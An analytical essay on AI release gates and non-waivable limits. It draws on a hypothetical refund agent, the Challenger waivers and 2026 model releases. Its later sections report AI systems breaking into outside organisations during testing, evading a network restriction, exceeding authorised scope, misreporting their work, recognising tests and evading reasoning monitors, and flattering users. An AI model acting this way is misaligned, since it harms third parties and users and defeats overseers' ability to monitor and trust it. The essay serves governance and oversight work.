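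Neither irreversibility nor the possibility of catastrophe works well alone as a reason never to accept a risk. A leaked email address can't become secret again, but few people would want a permanent ban on accepting any risk of leaking one. If any possibility of catastrophe were enough, nobody could release a capable model, since testing never shows that the chance is zero. A workable rule has to specify how much harm counts and what evidence would show that the safeguards prevent it. R-BED addresses the second point by requiring evidence that a system respects each absolute prohibition.

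### People who have not agreed

Under the EU's ban on intimate images, an image can be lawful if the person depicted explicitly consents, but no company can consent for them. By the same principle, a retailer could test an agent that leaks data with informed volunteers, using a database that holds only their details. The volunteers' consent would not allow the retailer to connect the agent to its customers' accounts.

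Lack of consent alone is too broad a reason to set an absolute limit on a risk. The retailer's delivery vans put pedestrians at risk without their consent, and society accepts this because the risk is small and an injured person can usually claim compensation. The case for an absolute limit is stronger when money can't repair the harm.

Suppose the agent can be talked into revealing a customer's address. Most customers would find this unpleasant, but one may be hiding from a violent former partner, and no payment would make that customer safe again. A team that ranked findings by the number of records exposed might rank this one below a large leak of card numbers, although banks can replace cards and refund fraud. So this ground can catch a serious harm that a ranking by scale would miss.

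### Tests that someone altered or never ran

An exception needs an entry for residual risk. If the retailer never tested whether its agent can exceed $200 through store credit, the accurate entry would be "unknown", and the executive would be accepting whatever the test might have shown.

This ground is different because it doesn't depend on the risk being large. It also lasts only until someone runs a valid test, which may take a day. Until then, the retailer can launch a suitably restricted version.

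An altered test is worse than a missing one because if an engineer or the agent changed the stored answers for one test, the same account may have changed others. The retailer should use a protected copy to restore every test that account could reach, then run them all again. It needs to do this even if the change was an honest mistake, because the old results are just as useless.

US federal policy is more permissive, since memorandum M-25-21 lets an agency waive testing that would unacceptably impede critical operations. Such a waiver is hard to defend when a failure that testing might have caught could kill someone.

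### A deployment guide with two answers

A guide from Standard Intelligence shows how a company might build a non-waivable limit into its release software. Standard Intelligence sells software that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act by preparing declarations of conformity and packaging evidence for submission. The guide appears on what looks like a development copy of the vendor's website. It is one vendor's recommendation and doesn't show how many companies work this way.

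Under Standard Intelligence's rules, a critical failure blocks release, with no exception process. A high failure also blocks release unless the AI governance lead approves an exception that records the reason, the compensating controls and the conditions for expiry. A medium failure produces only a warning.

The guide rates a failure as critical if it concerns a property relevant to compliance, such as fairness, complete logs or human oversight. Failures rated high include lower accuracy and slow responses. A retailer that copied these definitions might let one manager waive overpayments but let nobody waive incomplete logs. These definitions make sense for a company worried about breaking the law, but they are a poor way to judge which failures hurt people most.

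The guide also contradicts itself about fairness. On another page, Standard Intelligence calls the fairness check "non-negotiable" but lets the AI governance lead override it through a formal risk acceptance. The record of that acceptance must identify the group affected, explain the cause, assess the effect on people in the meantime, and give a date for the repair. Either rule is defensible on its own, but together they let a team that can't get an exception ask the same manager for a risk acceptance instead.

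Its enforcement is better because the release software checks that the tests ran on the exact version awaiting deployment and that a person approved it within the past 48 hours. The guide also warns that performance results are unreliable if test data has leaked into training. A retailer could adopt these checks and remove the conflicting route to approval.

### What OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2 threshold require

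OpenAI's *Critical* level is easy to confuse with a critical finding. A finding records a failure, whereas OpenAI's level describes how much harm a model could do because it is capable. OpenAI treats a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help.
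- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

A model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards during development and before release. These must stop malicious users from exploiting the model, and detect and contain any unauthorised harmful actions it takes. OpenAI may release the model once it judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

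Anthropic's *CB-2* threshold concerns models that could help people make novel chemical or biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, although it could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The distinction between giving such help and crossing the threshold may be sound, but it leaves much to the company's judgement.

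Crossing CB-2 would not automatically prevent a release either, because Anthropic's current policy usually leaves that decision to its executives, who base it on a Risk Report. Both companies' thresholds therefore require more scrutiny or protection, but the companies can still accept the risk.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. One was this evidence, and the other was an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation.

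On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer behind it. It had also combined flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary account full control. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

The release began two days later. OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then expand access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

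This looks most like a restriction that met the rule. At least on OpenAI's account, it was not an exception, because the company didn't claim a right to proceed with inadequate safeguards. The retailer would impose a similar restriction if it launched its refund agent without access to store credit, except that OpenAI kept the dangerous capability in the model and relied on safeguards to limit who could use it.

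The published evidence doesn't show whether those safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring, which may stop an attack that the model doesn't refuse. The announcement gives no success rate for attacks against all these safeguards together.

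OpenAI was still working out some of its requirements while Astra was under development, though it may not have lowered them. It paused some training for two weeks and then continued smaller work under stricter controls. It held back larger training runs for future versions until August 28, after setting higher safety and security requirements for them. These changes made the rules stricter, whereas a company rushing to get a product out might relax them. But when a company writes detailed requirements during a delay and then judges its own compliance, outsiders can't easily tell whether it would have held the release if the safeguards had fallen short.

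Astra also shows a weakness in limits on development. OpenAI had already built the model when testing showed that it might be Critical. A limit on development can stop further training or prevent people from using the model, but it can't prevent a company from unknowingly building a dangerous capability.

### Researchers' doubts about fixed limits

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about limits on AI systems that automate AI research. Eleven worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The interviewers defined a "red line" as a limit that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses it.

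Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the group was divided on red lines. Some researchers evidently took the risk seriously without thinking that a fixed limit was the right response. They raised three problems:

- **Specification.** A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger. A broad one, such as a ban on self-improvement, is hard to measure, because even ordinary software tools improve AI systems.
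- **Enforcement.** Checking compliance could be extremely difficult, and some researchers thought it might require unjustifiable surveillance.
- **Timing.** A limit set too early could block useful work, while one set too late would be useless.

Article 5 has the specification problem even though it is law. The Bundesnetzagentur says that applying it requires a case-by-case assessment, and lawyers can argue about which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate". Anthropic's apparently conflicting statements in November about its research threshold suggest that the threshold has the same problem.

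Even some proposed red lines contain an exception. Field and colleagues quote a declaration from an international meeting in Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval". This is closer to a requirement for human authorisation than to an absolute ban, because it allows copying or self-improvement that a person has approved.

Many of the sceptics preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Five participants clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds. According to the study's abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency measures, though some may also have wanted fixed limits. Reporting can expose a danger, but it doesn't replace a limit, because somebody still has to decide whether to stop.

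The interviews also suggest that a limit only on public release would fail to cover some dangerous models. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models internal if they could do AI research. A limit like OpenAI's, which also applies during development, covers such models.

These results are more useful as a source of arguments than as a measure of opinion. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, the sample was not random, and one author did the main coding. The participants were also discussing limits on a whole technology, which are harder to define than a rule against a retailer's agent revealing addresses.

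### Emergencies

An absolute limit will sometimes give the wrong answer. Whether that is a price worth paying depends on how well the person with the power to waive it would use that power. Suppose that proceeding is the right choice in a fraction g of requests and brings an average benefit B. In the other requests, proceeding causes an average net harm H, and the signer correctly refuses a fraction r of them. If the signer also approves every good request, allowing waivers is better than forbidding them when

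gB > (1 − g)(1 − r)H.

If g = 20% and r = 90%, waivers are worthwhile as long as H is less than 2.5 times B. The refund agent's overpayments could easily meet that condition. But if the harm is 100 times the benefit, the signer would have to refuse more than 99.75% of the bad requests for waivers to be worthwhile, which is a lot to expect of someone facing a launch. This is a reason to reserve absolute limits for harms that are very large compared with the benefit of proceeding.

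Some emergencies are predictable enough to put in the rule. The EU did this for police facing an imminent threat and for doctors treating someone who can't consent. If the retailer sells batteries that catch fire, its agent may be the fastest way to warn customers. The policy could allow an agent with an open finding for leaking addresses to send recall notices, provided it can't read accounts or answer questions.

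Nobody can foresee every emergency, though. If breaking an absolute limit were the only way to save lives, the person in charge might be right to break it. They should have to defend the decision afterwards as a breach, and the policy should not provide a way to approve it as an exception.

### Reclassification

If nobody can waive a critical finding but an executive can waive a high-severity one, people have a strong reason to rate a critical finding as high. The problem is worse when the same person rates the finding and approves the release. Under Standard Intelligence's guide, one technical expert classifies failures and approves routine releases. The guide warns that teams may dismiss real problems as low severity and recommends reviewing the classifications periodically, but it doesn't separate the two jobs.

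OpenAI rated its own model, Astra, at the highest level, Critical, so companies don't always choose the convenient label. But that label required more protection and did not prohibit release. If it had permanently barred release, OpenAI would have had a much stronger reason to find the evidence inconclusive.

A policy can reduce this temptation by basing its absolute limits on observable events rather than on assigned severity. If the policy forbids anyone to accept an agent that reveals another customer's address, the agent stays blocked even if someone lowers the finding from critical to high. A team could still argue that the test was faulty, but the independent verifier can check that.

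### A short list that changes only in public

The best reply to these objections is to keep the list short. It doesn't need to include every serious risk, because the ordinary gate still blocks deployment on critical and high findings. The retailer could start with these four entries.

| Nobody may accept | What the verifier looks for | What ends the block |
|---|---|---|
| A use that the law forbids | A repeatable prohibited output, and a lawyer outside the project who concludes that the ban applies | Safeguards that the lawyer and verifier find adequate, or withdrawal of the function |
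| Disclosure of stored payment details | Any confirmed case in which the agent reveals another customer's details | A passed closing test, or removal of the agent's access to those details |
| Disclosure of a customer's address | Any confirmed case in which the agent gives the address to someone else | A passed closing test, or removal of the agent's access to addresses |
| An altered or missing test for serious harm | A test file that doesn't match the protected copy, or a required test with no valid result | A valid test of this version, or a tested restriction that removes the risk |

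These entries are imperfect. For example, the third would miss a case where a criminal could work out an address from an agent's partial answers, even though no single reply reveals it. But the verifier can still open a high or critical finding for such a case, so the gap doesn't let the agent go straight to customers.

The retailer also has to change the list when it learns that an entry is too broad or too narrow. As with other requirements, any relaxation should apply only to later versions, and the retailer should publish it, with its reasons, before it starts evaluating the first of those versions. It could add a limit immediately if it discovered a new danger.

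The European Union followed a similar public process for its new bans. It published them, with reasons for their scope and exceptions, on July 24, 2026, more than four months before they were due to apply. That gave companies time to add safeguards or withdraw a product. A retailer can publish a revised list much faster, but it should still give customers and staff enough time to object before a launch depends on the change.

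## What happened when serious findings were waived or stopped a release

People who favour signed exceptions expect them to stay rare and short, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger tests that expectation. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to hold back a model tests whether a block contains the danger while engineers make the repair, as its supporters expect. An earlier OpenAI update, which the company released despite its testers' doubts, shows how a problem can get past a release check without anyone granting an exception.

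### The Challenger seal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas, and the secondary ring was supposed to hold if the primary ring failed.

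The booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected the joint to close tighter under pressure, but a 1977 test showed that it opened. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster, objected to the design several times over the next two years, but NASA kept it.

NASA ranked parts by "criticality", which is similar to severity. On November 24, 1980, it rated the joint 1R, meaning that a total failure could kill the crew but a backup existed. According to the same entry, nobody could verify the backup once pressure in the motor passed about 40% of its expected maximum. On December 17, 1982, after more tests, Marshall changed the rating to Criticality 1, the commission's term for a failure point with no backup.

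The new rating was more accurate, but it meant the joint broke a NASA rule that such systems must be able to survive a failure. On March 28, 1983, a week before the next shuttle flew, a senior official at headquarters signed a waiver. Two NASA managers told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, which the official denied. Many people at NASA and Thiokol kept believing that the backup would usually work, and some of their documents still rated the joint 1R long after the change.

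### Six waivers in a row

Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. When inspections after flights found damaged rings, Thiokol calculated that the gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, so NASA accepted the damage on a margin of about 5%.

In June 1985, inspectors opened a joint at the nozzle of a booster that had flown in April. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The secondary ring had held but was also damaged. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a "launch constraint" on the next flight and all later ones.

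Under Marshall's definition, a launch constraint was similar to a deployment gate. A serious open problem held up launches until someone resolved it or gave sufficient reason to think it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy told the commission that in practice he had to present the latest data at the review before each launch and show that the damage was within past experience. He waived the constraint for six flights in a row, from July 29, 1985, to January 12, 1986.

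Mulloy had imposed the constraint, could waive it himself, and was responsible for having the boosters ready to fly. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but senior managers apparently never learned of this one. The sixth waiver was as easy to grant as the first because repeated waivers didn't require more senior approval.

Each safe landing also seemed to support the next waiver. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. By the formula for clean trials, six flights without a disaster rule out only disaster rates above 39%, at 95% confidence. All 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last flight rule out only rates above 12%.

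Even those figures assume that the next flight resembles the earlier ones. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F at launch, 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight. The commission found heat damage to the O-rings on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. The night before the launch, managers looked only at the flights with damage. Those included both warm and cool launches, so the managers missed that damage was more common in the cold.

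One of NASA's safeguards may have made the damage more common. Before launch, technicians checked the seals by forcing air into each joint. At low pressure, the putty that shielded the rings could hide a ring that wasn't sealing, so NASA raised the pressure. But the higher pressure could also blow holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the ring. After NASA raised the pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with seal problems there rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds, it reached 88%.

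A compensating control can therefore pass its own test and still cause a new problem. If the refund agent told customers that refunds rejected under its $5,000 daily cap had gone through, the cap would limit the retailer's losses, but the false statements would be a second finding.

### How the problem came to be marked closed

In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a memo, dated December 6, that gave 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems, including the company's plans for future tests. On December 10, Thiokol sent Marshall a formal request to close them, which noted that the problem would not be fully resolved for some time.

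The commission's chairman asked Russell why he would close a problem that Thiokol was still trying to fix. "Because I was asked to do it," he replied.

Marshall's tracking system logged the request on December 18. On January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, a new entry marked the problem as closed. Mulloy and a colleague testified that they had rejected the request, and that the people who ran the system had made the entry by mistake while the letter was still under review. Because of that entry, nobody raised the constraint at the review for the flight, and the shuttle flew with no record of a constraint or a waiver.

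The finding was closed because someone requested it, although nobody entitled to make that decision had approved the closure. Under the strict view of closure, the tracker would have rejected the change until an independent verifier approved it. Marshall's push to clear old problems also shows the danger of judging a team by how long its findings stay open, because the team can improve that figure much more quickly by changing the record than by repairing things.

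An accurate record might not have stopped the launch, though. Mulloy had already waived the constraint six times, and he testified that he considered it waived for Challenger too.

A strictly enforced constraint might not have saved the crew either. It appeared on the record for the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed was a field joint, where workers connected the booster's segments at the launch site. One Marshall document suggests that the constraint covered all O-ring damage, but the record for the field joint didn't list a constraint. NASA thought the stronger air test had dealt with the nozzle problem, so it could have closed that problem in good faith and flown the shuttle with the field joint unrepaired. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers on July 31, 1985, that the same failure could happen in a field joint and kill people.

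For each new finding, somebody has to ask where else the weakness could be. If a certain wording works against the retailer's refund agent, it may also work against an agent that issues gift cards, so that agent needs its own test.

### How often exceptions multiply

Challenger shows that exceptions can become routine, but it doesn't show how often that happens. People investigated this series of waivers because it ended in a disaster. Suppose organisations grant 1,000 waivers for serious problems, and ten lead to disasters. Investigators would find a waiver behind each of the ten, and hardly anyone would write about the other 990.

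A retailer can get better evidence from its own tracker if it counts blocked releases and renewals as well as exceptions. Five exceptions mean something different if the gate blocked six releases than if it blocked 100. A simple total can also hide renewals. If the refund finding received six 14-day exceptions in a row, the agent would have been in service for 84 days under an exception meant to last 14.

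| What to count | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|
| Share of blocked releases that went ahead under an exception | The gate is a formality, or its tests are poor |
| Renewals for each finding, and total days under exception | The exception has replaced the repair |
| Days that each repair is overdue | The owner lacks time or authority |
| Share of closed findings that a retest reopens | People are closing findings too early |

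Counting overdue days would have exposed NASA's problem early. In April 1984, headquarters ordered a formal review of the procedures for sealing the joints, due by May 30. The final response came on August 19, 1985, nearly 15 months late. By then the shuttle had made eight more flights, six of them with seal problems.

### Doubts that never became a finding

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

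Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody specifically flagged it during this testing, and the company had no release test for it. The other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

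The users' reactions were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the trial looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had added a reward based on the same kind of ratings in training. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to please users would naturally do well in the trial. The retailer would make the same mistake if it trained the refund agent on customer ratings and then cited high ratings as evidence that the agent was ready, since a customer who talks the agent into a $500 refund will probably rate it highly.

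By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some people had therefore used the faulty update for four days or more, and withdrawing it could not undo the advice it had already given.

Nobody had recorded a finding that needed a waiver. A gate that counts only recorded findings and required tests would have let the update through. The retailer could cover such cases by letting any experienced tester hold a release for, say, two days while someone tries to turn the doubt into a test. If the test found no problem, the release would be two days late. For GPT-4o, testers might have given the old and new versions the same 100 conversations in which the user was wrong and counted how often each version agreed with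 the user.

OpenAI promised to make behaviour part of its release decisions. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and its tests for hallucination and deception had mainly tracked progress. Now hallucination, deception, reliability and personality could each block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' judgement, and even if users liked the model. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy. It didn't say how bad a problem would have to be to block a release, or who could overrule a block.

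### The release that OpenAI held back

OpenAI held off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. On September 28, 2026, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, it fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal broke the news.

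Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Journal, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also failed to report accurately what it had and hadn't done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October.

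Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A refund agent that improved in the same way could try harder to satisfy each customer and so exceed its $200 limit more often. An average of its scope and laziness scores might show no change, which is another reason to set a separate limit for scope violations.

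The decision fits OpenAI's 2025 promise, but the public statements don't show whether a written rule blocked the release or executives used their judgement. They also don't show how often the model failed, what failure rate OpenAI would have accepted, whether anyone asked for an exception, or whether Jain, who announced the decision, also made it. Whether there was a written rule matters because a rule would also bind the company next time, when a rival may be about to launch something better.

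Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but said that OpenAI hadn't publicly defined what it meant by scope and authorisation. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he called for independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli, another scientist quoted there, pointed out that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. The block may have prevented a serious incident or delayed a model that would have done little damage, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

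### The version that followed

OpenAI planned to find out what caused the problems and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault doesn't necessarily remove the fault. He wanted evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. The refund agent is retested with new conversations for the same reason.

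Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. The launch came days before OpenAI's rival Anthropic was due to list on the stock market. A release gate has to withstand this kind of pressure, though the timing doesn't show that OpenAI rushed.

thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's own safety summary. GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model released with it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", which suggests that the company now tracks this failure separately.

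Accurate reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 even though it did worse in that area than GPT-6, the model people were already using. GPT-6.2 may report its work more accurately than GPT-6.1 did, because OpenAI's summary compares it with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have repaired the original fault and judged the remaining one less serious, or it may have accepted part of the original fault. Outsiders could tell which if there were a public record of the finding, the test for closing it and any exception.

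The same summary suggests that release tests may be getting less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

Models that companies hold back often reach the public later in some form. KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster, notes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model earlier in 2026 and released a version of it several months later. Blocking a release gives the company time to fix the model, so the value of the block depends on whether anyone checks the fix before the next release.

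### Harm before release

Blocking a release keeps the model away from customers, but the company usually continues to train, test and use it. Several incidents that came to light in 2026 involved models at these stages, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. On September 20, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to train offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

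A release gate could not have stopped any of these incidents, because nobody was trying to release the models. The people affected were employees of outside organisations, not customers. Those organisations had no part in the tests and may not have known that the models existed.

OpenAI later tested a reconstruction of the Hugging Face incident and concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. If so, the company already had adequate protection but wasn't using it where the agents were running. The conclusion depends on OpenAI's own reconstruction. Safeguards built for customers might also interfere with a security test that needs the model to attack something.

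OpenAI responded by slowing development as well as releases. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety when it paused training in August. After the September incident, it paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. This goes further than blocking a launch and is closer to what the gate's *stop* output requires.

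### Gates for internal use, testing and training

Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well as outside, but sets an "extremely high bar" for those it gives to users. A higher standard for release is reasonable when release exposes more people. The lower internal standard still has to protect people outside the company, so internal use, testing and training each need their own gate.

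| Use | What can go wrong while release is blocked | What its gate should check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The agent misuses the access that staff give it | Open findings, judged against the tools and data that staff will connect |
| Testing | The agent gets out while testers are looking for failures | Whether the environment holds even if the agent misbehaves |
| Training | The agent changes, so earlier results stop applying | The environment before the run, and saved versions during it |

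The retailer can apply the ordinary gate to internal use as a separate intended use. Suppose customers can't use the refund agent directly, but staff use it to answer customer emails. If the agent still has the refund tool, a customer can email the phrase that triggered the overpayment and get the same overpayment. If the agent can only draft replies for staff to check, the overpayment finding doesn't need to block it.

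Critical findings can't also block testing, because a tester has to run the faulty agent to find out whether a repair worked and the finding can be closed. The gate for testing should therefore check the test environment instead of requiring the agent to be safe. The retailer's 200 adversarial trials were harmless only if the refund tool in the test couldn't reach the real payment processor. Before trials like these start, someone other than the testers should confirm that the tool is cut off by trying to send a payment out.

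Training is harder because each round produces a slightly different model. If a training run saves a version every hour and a full set of tests takes six hours, the results will be for a version that is already six hours old. The environment has to contain whatever the model becomes in the meantime, so the company should test the environment first and set points at which the run stops if the latest results are missing or bad. One such point could be the safety review that OpenAI described in November, which takes place before a model moves to its next stage.

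Monitoring helps only if somebody can act on it quickly. Mint reports that in the September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run. An agent that took one action every ten seconds could take 900 during that delay. An automatic stop could have ended the run hours earlier, while better detection would have gained at most 15 minutes. The company can test that stop before training begins, just as the retailer tests its refund cap.

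Restarting also needs a decision through the gate, because a pause doesn't fix the fault. OpenAI restarted training on October 1, after it used teams of AI agents to try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It also barred the models from the internet during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI also resumed internal use of its most advanced models.

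Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. The patches may work, so this doesn't show that the restart was unsafe. But in the retailer's tracker, those findings would still be pending verification, and any rated critical or high would keep the block in force until an independent verifier had retested them.
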